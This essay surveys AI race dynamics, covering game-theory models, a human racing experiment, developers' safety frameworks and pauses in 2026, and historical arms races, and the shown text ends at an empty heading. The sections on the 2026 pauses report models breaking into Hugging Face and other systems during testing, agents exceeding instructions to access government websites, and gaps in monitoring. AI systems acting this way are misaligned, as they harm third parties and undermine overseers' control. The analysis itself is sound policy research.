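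Knowing a rival's position also has mixed effects. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that competitors who learn they are far apart may compete less, while those who learn they are close may cut safety drastically to win. They conclude that public information makes a race less risky than private information does, except when the race is highly decisive. This is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's result because their firms use the information to enforce restraint over time, whereas the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues has no later stage at which to punish a firm that hurries. Transparency should therefore help most where developers can respond to what they see and where a single burst of speed can't decide the race.

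### An experiment with human players

These models assume that firms calculate perfectly, but people may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers online and asked each to act for a company in a technology race. The main analysis covers 338 participants.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone further won a £2 bonus, and tied players split it.

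At the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds, in a group with a 60% maximum, had a 40% chance of a setback.

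Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses: that people would play more safely with a 90% maximum than with a 60% maximum, and that their taste for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would predict how often they played Unsafe. But participants chose Unsafe in 56% of rounds at both levels, and their choices in the gambling task did not predict how often they did so.

Members of the 10% group chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the 60% group is small and only just statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers allowed for players' characteristics and examined individual rounds. The lower risk may not be the whole explanation, because the researchers added the 10% group later and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

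The rules may help explain why the higher maximum had so little effect. A lead of half a step won the whole bonus, so the game rewarded a little danger at every risk level. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe ties and earns about £1.18. One Unsafe choice wins the race, and even with a 90% maximum it brings only a 10% risk of a setback, so average earnings rise to about £1.99. Playing Unsafe every time would lower them to about 24p.

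Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, which they had not preregistered. The clearest was that a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were about twice as high if the other player had chosen it in the previous round. People who started with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later. The response to rivals looks like the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm does what it expects the other to do. But the analysis can't prove that one choice caused the next, since both players' choices depend on everything that has happened in the race.

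The finding in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the odds of a participant choosing Unsafe rose by about a third for each step they were behind. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis accounted for the player's first move, and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe choice, the pattern tended to reverse, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. A player could fall behind only by choosing Safe more often than the rival, so it is hard to separate the effect of being behind from the habits that put the player there.

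The experiment is better evidence about how people react to a rival's behaviour than about how companies handle a catastrophic risk. A company has engineers, lawyers and a board to check its decisions, and it has far more to lose than the players' £2. It often can't see whether a rival has cut corners, whereas each player saw every choice the other made. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, so there was no shared hazard. Every pair competed under the same rules for the same bonus, so the results can't show whether a smaller prize would have made people more careful.

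Replacing the volunteers with AI would not solve these problems. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had frontier language models play the same game and a version for more than two companies. It found that the models followed more extreme policies than people did.

The game also leaves out diffusion. A player who was behind could catch up only by choosing Unsafe while the other chose Safe, but a real developer can often catch up by copying. A version that moved the follower forward a little each round, regardless of either player's choice, would test whether copying makes followers more careful or leaders more reckless. If both players lost their earnings after a setback, it would also test the effect of the shared hazard.

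## AI companies' safety decisions under close competition

In the racing experiment, people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had chosen it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a rule for this kind of situation. The framework covers three dangerous abilities a model might have: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. If an ability counts as High, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing the model. If the ability counts as Critical, OpenAI needs safeguards even during development, and must stop work on the model until it has decided what they should be.

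### What companies say they will do if a rival is careless

Under the framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer builds or releases an equally dangerous system with weaker ones. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, a condition OpenAI included "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

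A safeguard does less good once a capability has spread. If OpenAI's model refuses to help someone attack a power grid, the refusal may prevent the attack when no other model can help, but it achieves little when the attacker can download one that will. The refusal still inconveniences customers with honest reasons for asking. The spread of AI capabilities can therefore give a developer a reason to drop safeguards, even if the reward for winning the race and the size of the leader's lead stay the same.

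Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. Such a clause could let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. Suppose three developers have safeguards that experts would rate 10, 9 and 4 out of 10. If all three had the same clause, the first two could drop to 5 and still be more protective than the third. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but each company judges the effect of its own change, and several small changes could add up to a large one.

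In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In its revised policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong precautions, the result could be "a world that is less safe". Yet in June the company called for a global pause. Its position resembles that of Fudenberg and Koh's firms at intermediate levels of risk, which would rather slow down together but won't do it alone.

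AI companies' safety policies commonly include commitments to halt development, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But these policies are voluntary, and a company can rewrite its own if keeping a commitment would put it at a competitive disadvantage.

### Quicker tests and missing monitors

The 2025 framework also relied more on automated tests, which OpenAI said it needed to keep up with more frequent model improvements. That same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to examine some models, whereas testers had six months with GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, some weeks before publishing a safety report on it, and explained that the first release was experimental.

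Race models predict shorter safety tests, but the number of days spent testing is a crude measure of care. Automated tests can put thousands of questions to an AI model in an afternoon, though they only check for dangers that somebody has already thought of, and human testers need time to find the others.

A more serious lapse came to light in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run and test in which a model could use tools.

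OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it covers, so a developer with a fixed number of chips can do about a sixth less of that work. This is the trade-off between safety and speed assumed in the 2013 race model. But OpenAI may have left the gap in its monitoring because it misjudged which tests were dangerous, rather than to save chips.

Other companies also had accidents. Anthropic found that its models had breached real systems during evaluations. Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company misconfigured a test (*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). Competition may have contributed to all of these accidents, but a developer with no rivals could also misconfigure a test.

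### The pauses of 2026

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a different model then in development.

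By 18 August OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It said tighter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its frontier research. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any of its AI development because of safety concerns.

A second pause followed in September, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions and, in some cases, accessed government websites without authorisation. This time the company stopped training its most advanced models. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which also says that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

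On 28 September OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

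In late 2026, the best open-weight models were two to three months behind the best closed ones, so a leading company that stopped all work for two weeks would lose about a fifth of its lead over open-weight models. OpenAI's two-week pause covered only some of its work.

Customers may hardly have noticed the August pause. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, within five weeks of announcing that the model might have Critical abilities. The Chinese journalist 刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the pause would affect more distant releases.

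### Why OpenAI slowed down

Altman told OpenAI staff in September that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with other developers, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI has also said that pausing carries a competitive disadvantage. If widespread adoption had made winning less valuable, OpenAI could have slowed down without worrying much about its rivals.

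OpenAI was under commercial pressure too. In the second quarter of 2026, it earned $6.7 billion in revenue, while Anthropic earned more than $11.5 billion. OpenAI's operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in three months, and 刘 cites reports that some shareholders were disappointed. OpenAI therefore had strong reasons to hurry, which makes a weaker incentive to race an unlikely explanation for its decision to pause.

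The accidents are a better explanation for the slowdown. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but when it explained the slowdown, it listed that incident first. It then listed the evidence about Astra, which had triggered a commitment in its framework. OpenAI could have rewritten that commitment, as Anthropic had done with its own six months earlier, but doing so just after a break-in would have looked very bad. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did begin to revise the framework that August, while adding monitoring and stronger safeguards.

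Fear of lawsuits or new laws may also have contributed to the pauses. Members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, and the Trump administration was working on a process for evaluating models before their release. OpenAI told the administration that it planned to delay GPT-6.1 Astra, and announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet the president. All of these pressures came within a few weeks of one another, so it's impossible to tell from the timing of the pauses which mattered most.

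刘 describes online commenters who doubted that safety was the real reason. Some suspected marketing, and others thought that companies might start to blame safety when a training run had gone badly. Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is true. A chip shortage could also have reduced the loss from a pause, because chips that are not training a model may be able to serve customers. In September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to preserve capacity. But a shortage does not explain why OpenAI chose to use more computing power for monitoring.

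No one can observe how OpenAI would have behaved that summer with a one-year lead. It might have paused for months, or tested its models thoroughly enough beforehand that it never needed to pause. Companies also have good reason to publicise their restraint and keep quiet about the tests they skip, so the public record probably makes them look more careful than they are. Data on many releases by several developers would be better evidence, because it could show whether they test for longer when their nearest rival is further behind.

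### When competition rewards care

Competition can encourage safety if customers notice accidents. Businesses don't want an AI agent that ignores instructions while using their computers, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to delay GPT-6.1 Astra. In June 2026, Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for hacking, and one of its executives called the release "deliberately more conservative". A reputation for caution may help sell AI to banks and hospitals, but Anthropic's higher revenue doesn't prove that it did.

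*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews economic research on when competition makes firms careful. The effect depends largely on whether an accident hurts customers or other people. Customers who know that a product is dangerous will pay less for it or buy another. When products are close substitutes, firms may compete so hard on safety that they take more care than the risk justifies. Diffusion makes AI models easier to substitute for one another, so it could improve safety in this way.

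Other effects of competition discourage firms from investing in safety. Customers often can't judge how safe a product is, and reputation gives a firm less incentive to make its product safe as competitors multiply or their products become more alike. Safety research also has a fixed cost, so it is less profitable when more firms divide the market.

Suppose a new safety method costs $100 million to develop and makes an AI service worth $1 more to each customer. A developer with 200 million customers could earn twice the cost. If four developers had 50 million customers each, none could recover more than half the cost unless the method also attracted customers from the others. Trout finds the overall evidence mixed on whether competition makes products safer and on how much liability helps.

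The incentive to prevent accidents is weaker when the victims are not customers. One of Trout's examples is an AI model that escapes to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. The Hugging Face break-in the following summer was similar in kind. The victims of such an accident cannot punish the developer by refusing to buy its product, so they depend mainly on the courts.

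Courts can only make a company pay what it has. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets runs a 1% risk of an accident that would cost other people $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $1 billion because it would go bankrupt after paying $100 billion. If it could remove the risk for $2 billion, society would be $8 billion better off on average, but the developer would be $1 billion worse off.

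Insurance can correct some of this. An insurer that has to pay for accidents will charge a risky developer more, so the developer saves money each year by being careful. But a company that could never pay for a catastrophe has little reason to insure against one. Trout therefore suggests that governments require a few major developers to buy catastrophe cover, preferably from a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Studies of environmental damage have found that firms take less care when they can't pay for the harm they might cause, and that compulsory insurance can help. Trout's employer underwrites AI risks and has an interest in the idea, though it did not fund the research.

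Insurance would work least well against the worst shared hazards. Insurers normally set prices using past losses, which don't exist for a disaster that has never happened, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt the insurer. Customers can't compare developers on such risks either. A developer could earn an excellent reputation by preventing the small failures customers see every week while neglecting a danger that might appear only once.

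### The call to pace the frontier

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis soon supported the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools that pacing would require.

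Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. This could happen if the rules were so expensive to follow that new competitors could not enter. If the rules applied only to the leaders, though, followers would catch up while the leaders waited. A developer's support for slowing AI development may therefore depend on which companies have to slow down.

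### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes four layers of control, under which each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, although it leaves room for governments to turn these steps into law later.

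The accord also places no limit on how fast companies develop AI, so Gan expects that it will not slow the race. Each developer still gains as much as before by arriving sooner. Audits could make development safer by improving safety research, but developers in his model again speed up in response. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 66%, or to 63% if developers did not speed up.

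Gan's model treats safety work and speed as separate choices, so it probably underestimates how much audits can slow a company down. OpenAI stopped some of its training because the work did not meet its safety requirements, which shows that a safety requirement can slow a company even if it sets no limit on speed. An auditor with the power to stop a training run could have the same effect, but the accord provides no penalty for a company that continues anyway. It also does not require companies to publish audit results, so a developer that wants to slow down only if its rivals do would still have to trust their claims that they are slowing down.

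### A shared limit on capability

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as people became more confident in the safeguards, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before exceeding each limit. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but it has not decided the exact threshold or how a developer would pass it.

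The proposal addresses the fear of slowing down alone. If every developer has to stop at the same point, none falls behind. But the developers need a way to measure when a model has reached the limit. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A score of 6 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word or piece of a word as if it were choosing among six equally likely options.

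A small difference in perplexity can represent a large difference in computing. Perplexity is e raised to the power of a model's loss, so the loss formula that Gundlach and colleagues use also gives perplexity. By that formula, lowering perplexity from 6 to 5.8 takes about 20 times as much computing. A small measurement error could therefore put a model on the wrong side of the limit.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that developers could easily manipulate it. He also thought a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without improving its text prediction.

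### The antitrust suit

Competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to slow down. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks. Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one, and OpenAI has promised to develop voluntary standards with other companies "with or without government support".

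The subscribers' concern is reasonable, because companies that agree to improve their products more slowly can save money at their customers' expense and could use safety as an excuse. But in the race models, a rule that every developer follows reduces the danger far more than one company's restraint, and competitors can't agree on such a rule without talking to one another.

Gan suggests treating agreements on safety standards and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. American guidance already lets regulators weigh the benefits and harms of some joint research and standard-setting. In Gan's model, slower research leaves more computing power for customers, who could use existing AI models more but would wait longer for better ones. The model does not include prices, so it cannot show whether customers would be better off.

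## Races between states when technology spreads

Nobody can impose rules on rival governments the way a government can on companies in its territory. Before the First World War, Britain and Germany competed to build battleships, and the race grew more intense after both had the same new design. Britain introduced it with HMS *Dreadnought*, begun in October 1905 and put into service in December 1906. According to 1914-1918-online's *Dreadnought, HMS* (2016), a typical battleship of the time had four 12-inch guns. *Dreadnought* had ten, and its steam turbines made it faster than any other battleship.

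*Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete, including Britain's own, so Britain lost the benefit of having many more of them than Germany. Germany's first comparable ship, *Nassau*, entered service in October 1909, less than three years after *Dreadnought*. At the end of that year Britain had seven of the new ships and Germany had two, counting battlecruisers, which carried similar guns but gave up armour for speed. A German law of 1908 provided for four more of these ships a year, and in 1909 public alarm pushed the British government into ordering eight. When war broke out in August 1914, Britain had 29 and Germany had 17, according to 1914-1918-online.

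Copying reduced Britain's lead but did not make control of the sea less valuable. Britain imported much of its food and governed an overseas empire, so it needed that control whether or not Germany had modern ships. Germany could not have matched Britain's stock of old battleships, but it could hope to keep up in building modern ones, which both countries had only just begun to do.

Historians disagree about how far HMS Dreadnought caused the Anglo-German naval race. Critics accused Admiral John Fisher, who headed the navy, of throwing away Britain's advantage by building it. But Germany had passed its first major naval law in 1898, so the rivalry was older than the ship. Other navies were close to the same design. The National Interest's *The First Real Battleship* reports that Japan and the United States began considering ships armed mainly with big guns in 1904, and that Japan started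 building one in 1905. If Britain had waited, its old fleet might have lost its value anyway.

Historians also disagree about what Fisher wanted. According to the naval history site Navy General Board, the American historian Arthur Marder saw *Dreadnought* as a key part of Fisher's reform of the navy. Ross (2010) argues in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)* that Fisher meant the ship to demonstrate new technology, and planned to make battleships unnecessary by using submarines and fast armoured cruisers. If Ross is right, Fisher helped start a race to build battleships even though he hoped to replace them.

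*Dreadnought* probably did not create the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany, but it let Germany compete on more equal terms. The case is less useful for judging safety, because the two navies shared no hazard except war. A badly built German battleship would have endangered its own crew and helped the British.

### Does the first inventor gain most?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks governments overrate being first. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that a country gains more power by spreading a general-purpose technology through its economy than by inventing it. A general-purpose technology is one that many industries can use and keep improving, such as electricity or computing. The inventor may earn high profits in one new industry for some years, but the larger gain comes over decades, as ordinary firms change how they work. That gain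 depends on how many engineers can adapt the technology to new uses.

Suppose a technology raises productivity by 10% wherever firms use it. The country that invented it uses it in a fifth of its economy and gains 2%. A rival that started five years later but uses it in three-fifths of its economy gains 6%.

In one of Ding's cases, from about 1870 to 1914, Germany led the new chemical industry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes, yet the United States became the strongest economy. Ding attributes this largely to machine tools, which let factories make interchangeable parts. American manufacturers used these tools to make guns, then sewing machines, bicycles and cars. Colleges trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, and engineers agreed on standards for parts such as screws, so methods moved easily from one industry to another.

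The United States also had a huge home market, plentiful raw materials and millions of immigrants, so it is hard to say how much of its rise came from the spread of machine tools. But if Ding is right and AI follows the same pattern, a country would gain little by building a frontier model a few months before its rivals, and its government would gain more by training people to use AI than by hurrying developers.

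The opposing view is that AI could give the leader a decisive military advantage before anyone can copy it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that once AI does AI research, progress might speed up until it produces superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A state that controlled it might find its rivals' nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence, and its rivals could then no longer deter it.

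Critics doubt several of these steps. The political scientist James Fearon argues that states could protect their nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to defeat. Others expect spies to steal the advantage, or point out that an army still has to buy, build and learn to use whatever an AI designs.

Ding's theory concerns growth over decades, so it cannot rule out a sudden military advantage. Such an advantage matters in a race if the leader can use it before others copy the technology. A technology that reaches every major power within a year could still decide a conflict if the leader needs only six months to use it.

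A belief in decisive advantage could be dangerous even if it is wrong. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race for superintelligence defeats its own purpose. If being first brings military dominance, a rival that sees itself losing has a strong reason to attack before the leader finishes. Rendall and colleagues think that nuclear-armed states would hesitate to start such a war, especially while superintelligence is only a theory, but might take the risk if they could see a rival's AI improving very quickly.

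### When a capable follower takes the most risk

In the 2013 race model, two equal rivals who know each other's capabilities take no precautions. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe reach a different result in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper. In their model, two states learn more about a technology over time. At each stage, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful system it can build, or deploy a weaker one that it understands better. The more powerful system gives the state a better chance of winning but is also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology safely.

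An example with invented numbers shows why a follower might deploy a risky system. Suppose the follower will lose if it does nothing, and it counts a disaster as a loss of 100 and a rival's victory as a loss of 80, so enmity is 0.8. If it deploys its best system now, it has a 40% chance of winning and a 20% chance of causing a disaster. In the remaining 40% of cases, the system achieves nothing and the rival wins. The expected loss from deploying is 52, with 20 from the risk of disaster and 32 from the risk of the rival's victory. This is less than the certain loss of 80 from doing nothing, so the follower deploys.

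If a rival's victory costs only 30, gambling has an expected loss of 32 and the follower waits. It also waits if a rival's victory costs 80 but its own system has just a 2% chance of winning, since the expected loss from gambling is then about 82. In this example, the follower gambles when

enmity × (chance of winning + chance of disaster) > chance of disaster

Both chances are on the left because a disaster, like a win, prevents the rival's victory.

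A follower that catches up can deploy an equally powerful system that it understands better, with perhaps a 2% chance of disaster. When enmity is high, catching up can therefore make the race safer. When enmity is moderate, the follower deploys nothing while it is behind, so catching up makes the race more dangerous by adding a second state that takes some risk.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe compare the follower to a runner. A runner far behind gives up, and one level with the leader can win fairly, but one slightly behind may be able to win only by cutting across the track. Diffusion between bitter rivals could therefore raise the danger before lowering it, because copying first brings a hopeless follower close enough to win by gambling, and only later close enough to win without gambling.

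They also find that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. In one calculation, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If each use of a state's most powerful system has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, neither state uses it until it is fully safe. If safety research lowers that chance to just under 17%, both use their most powerful systems at every stage, and the total risk rises. Further safety improvements then reduce it. This effect is weaker among bitter enemies, who may already be using their most dangerous systems.

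These results may understate the danger. When the model allows several stable outcomes, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study the least risky one, but real governments may fail to coordinate on it. The researchers also expect that a third or fourth competitor would make evenly matched rivals less patient, because each would have a smaller chance of winning safely later.

### When states misjudge their rivals

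Governments often do not know whether they are ahead. In a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, rivals that learn their relative positions race less intensely if they are far apart and more intensely if they are close.

Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness. In one of the paper's calculations, where enmity is 0.9 and capability ranges from 0 to 1.44, states are safer with public information if decisiveness is below 6 and with private information if it is above 6. At a decisiveness of 6, a score advantage of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning.

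If even a slight advantage guarantees a win, public knowledge of both states' capabilities is dangerous whenever the two are closely matched. If each state knows only its own capabilities, a weak state takes more risks but usually loses to a stronger, more careful rival. A reckless state is likely to win only if both are weak, which happens less often. States that do not know even their own capabilities are at least as safe as states that know only their own, because they cannot tell whether skimping on safety would help them.

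The missile race of the 1950s illustrates this. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles like sausages. He hoped the Americans would give up, but they could not see how many he had. The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when American officials learned the real number, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The Americans kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965.

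When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the United States had evidence that its rival was slightly ahead. President Eisenhower had not treated speed as a priority, but he now pushed forward a delayed American satellite project. After a failed attempt in December, the United States launched its first satellite in January 1958.

South Africa avoided provoking a similar response by hiding its nuclear weapons programme. It assembled its first bomb in 1979 and five more by 1990, but its rivals did not start their own programmes.

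These cases illustrate the model but do not test it well. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit their categories, and the missile case is mainly about how many weapons each side built. None of the three shows how carefully engineers worked. The missile case is still a good example of a government racing against a rival that is far behind.

### Buying restraint with technology

A leader might persuade a follower to leave the race by sharing some of its technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they are not making weapons. In the paper's model, two states make ordinary AI discoveries until one reaches a breakthrough that gives it a large and lasting advantage. Research also causes occasional accidents that harm both states.

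Under the bargain, the follower stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader is then certain to reach the breakthrough first, the follower gets useful technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents. If either breaks the bargain, both go back to racing.

Paying the follower in cash is often less reliable than sharing technology with it. A follower that takes the money and stops research falls further behind each year, until it is too weak to threaten the leader and the leader can stop paying. The follower can foresee this and may refuse the money. Sharing technology keeps the follower close enough to race again if the leader breaks its promise.

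When the stakes are high, whether the bargain works depends on the size of the gap between leader and follower. In one example, the winner gains 1 in every period after the breakthrough and the loser loses 4. The bargain then works only if the follower is two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it prefers to try to win, and if it is three or more behind, the leader sees too little danger to share anything. If the loser loses only 1, the follower would accept the bargain at any gap, but the leader would no longer offer it. Lower stakes can therefore remove the leader's reason to share in return for restraint.

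Stafford and Trager use the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which the UN General Assembly approved in 1968, as their real-world case. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a simple ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Countries without these weapons objected that they would get nothing in return, and several could have built a bomb within a decade. The final treaty promised them help with peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries are now able to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

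The treaty may explain part of that restraint, but so may military alliances that promised to protect countries without nuclear weapons. Some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. But one of them found that countries in the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme, though governments that did not want the bomb may have been more willing to sign.

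A similar bargain would be harder to make for AI. Inspectors can check whether a country is enriching uranium to the level a bomb needs, but the same AI model can write business software, attack computer systems and help design its successor. Open-weight releases are another problem, because a follower that can already download models a few months old will not give up much to get them from the leader. Advanced chips would be a better offer, since they cannot be downloaded and the leader can stop deliveries, but they would also help the follower race if it broke the agreement.

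### When a pause serves both states

Two states might also stop racing without any payment if they feared disaster enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause. If a state that races wins, there is a 15% chance that its AI escapes control and harms both states. A state that pauses takes no such risk but is less likely to finish first.

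To a state, winning safely is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe is worth −C. In the 2013 model, a disaster is no worse than a rival's victory when enmity is at its highest, but here C can be as large as a state believes it to be.

Two thresholds determine how the states behave. P is the leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and m is decisiveness. The follower is willing to join a pause if

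C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15m)) × P − 1

The leader pauses even against a rival that races if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^(0.15m) − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

With decisiveness at 10, the formulas give these results.

| Lead | Winner's advantage | A joint pause can last if C is at least | Both states cannot keep racing if C is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
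| 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.9 |

Suppose the winner takes everything, so W is 1, and both states rate the harm from catastrophe at 2. If one state leads by 0.1, they race. The leader would accept a joint pause, but the follower would break it because it would probably lose if it complied. If diffusion removes the lead, a joint pause becomes possible. Each state would keep to it if it trusted the other to do the same.

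Suppose both states put the cost at 6. With a lead of 0.1, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, because it can go slowly and still have a reasonable chance of winning. The follower then prefers to pause too. If the lead disappears, neither state will pause unless it expects the other to, so mistrust could restart the race. Closing the lead therefore makes a pause possible at a lower level of fear, but makes it depend more on trust.

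Halving the prize lowers every threshold in the table. Lower decisiveness also helps. When the states are level and W is 1, reducing decisiveness from 10 to 5 lowers one threshold from 1.6 to 0.8 and the other from 8.9 to 2.2.

A larger lead creates a different problem. If the lead is 0.2, W is 1 and C is 2, the leader pauses while the follower races to overtake it. The follower resembles the capable follower in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, though here it has a chance because the leader is cautious.

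Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more afraid of losing control of AI, which would raise C. They cite public letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several governments have created since 2023. This is weak evidence about the thresholds, because a government can fund a safety institute and still believe losing the race would be worse. Two of the researchers are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence until developers can show it is safe.

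The word "pause" is also slightly misleading, because in the equations one of the states still builds superintelligence after both pause, but does so safely. The model therefore better explains why states might agree to go slowly than why they might keep to a permanent ban. Each state also chooses only once, so neither can respond if the other secretly starts again.

### Are the United States and China racing?

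American officials often describe AI as a race with China. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and Donald Trump later wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to reach superintelligence first. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements do not suggest an urgent effort to win. They cite research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of China racing came almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States. Many of these people work in the technology industry, which could benefit from lighter regulation.

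One piece of evidence on the other side is that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with investments of more than $53 billion. That is one company's plan, though, and a secret government programme might leave no public trace.

China's published policy puts more weight on adoption. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027. That is close to the strategy Ding's theory recommends. But a country can try to spread AI through its economy while also trying to build the most powerful model, so the plan does not prove that China is uninterested in being first.

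The missile race shows why it matters whether China is racing. If American leaders wrongly believe it is, they may hurry, and China may then decide it has to hurry too.

### Export controls and open models

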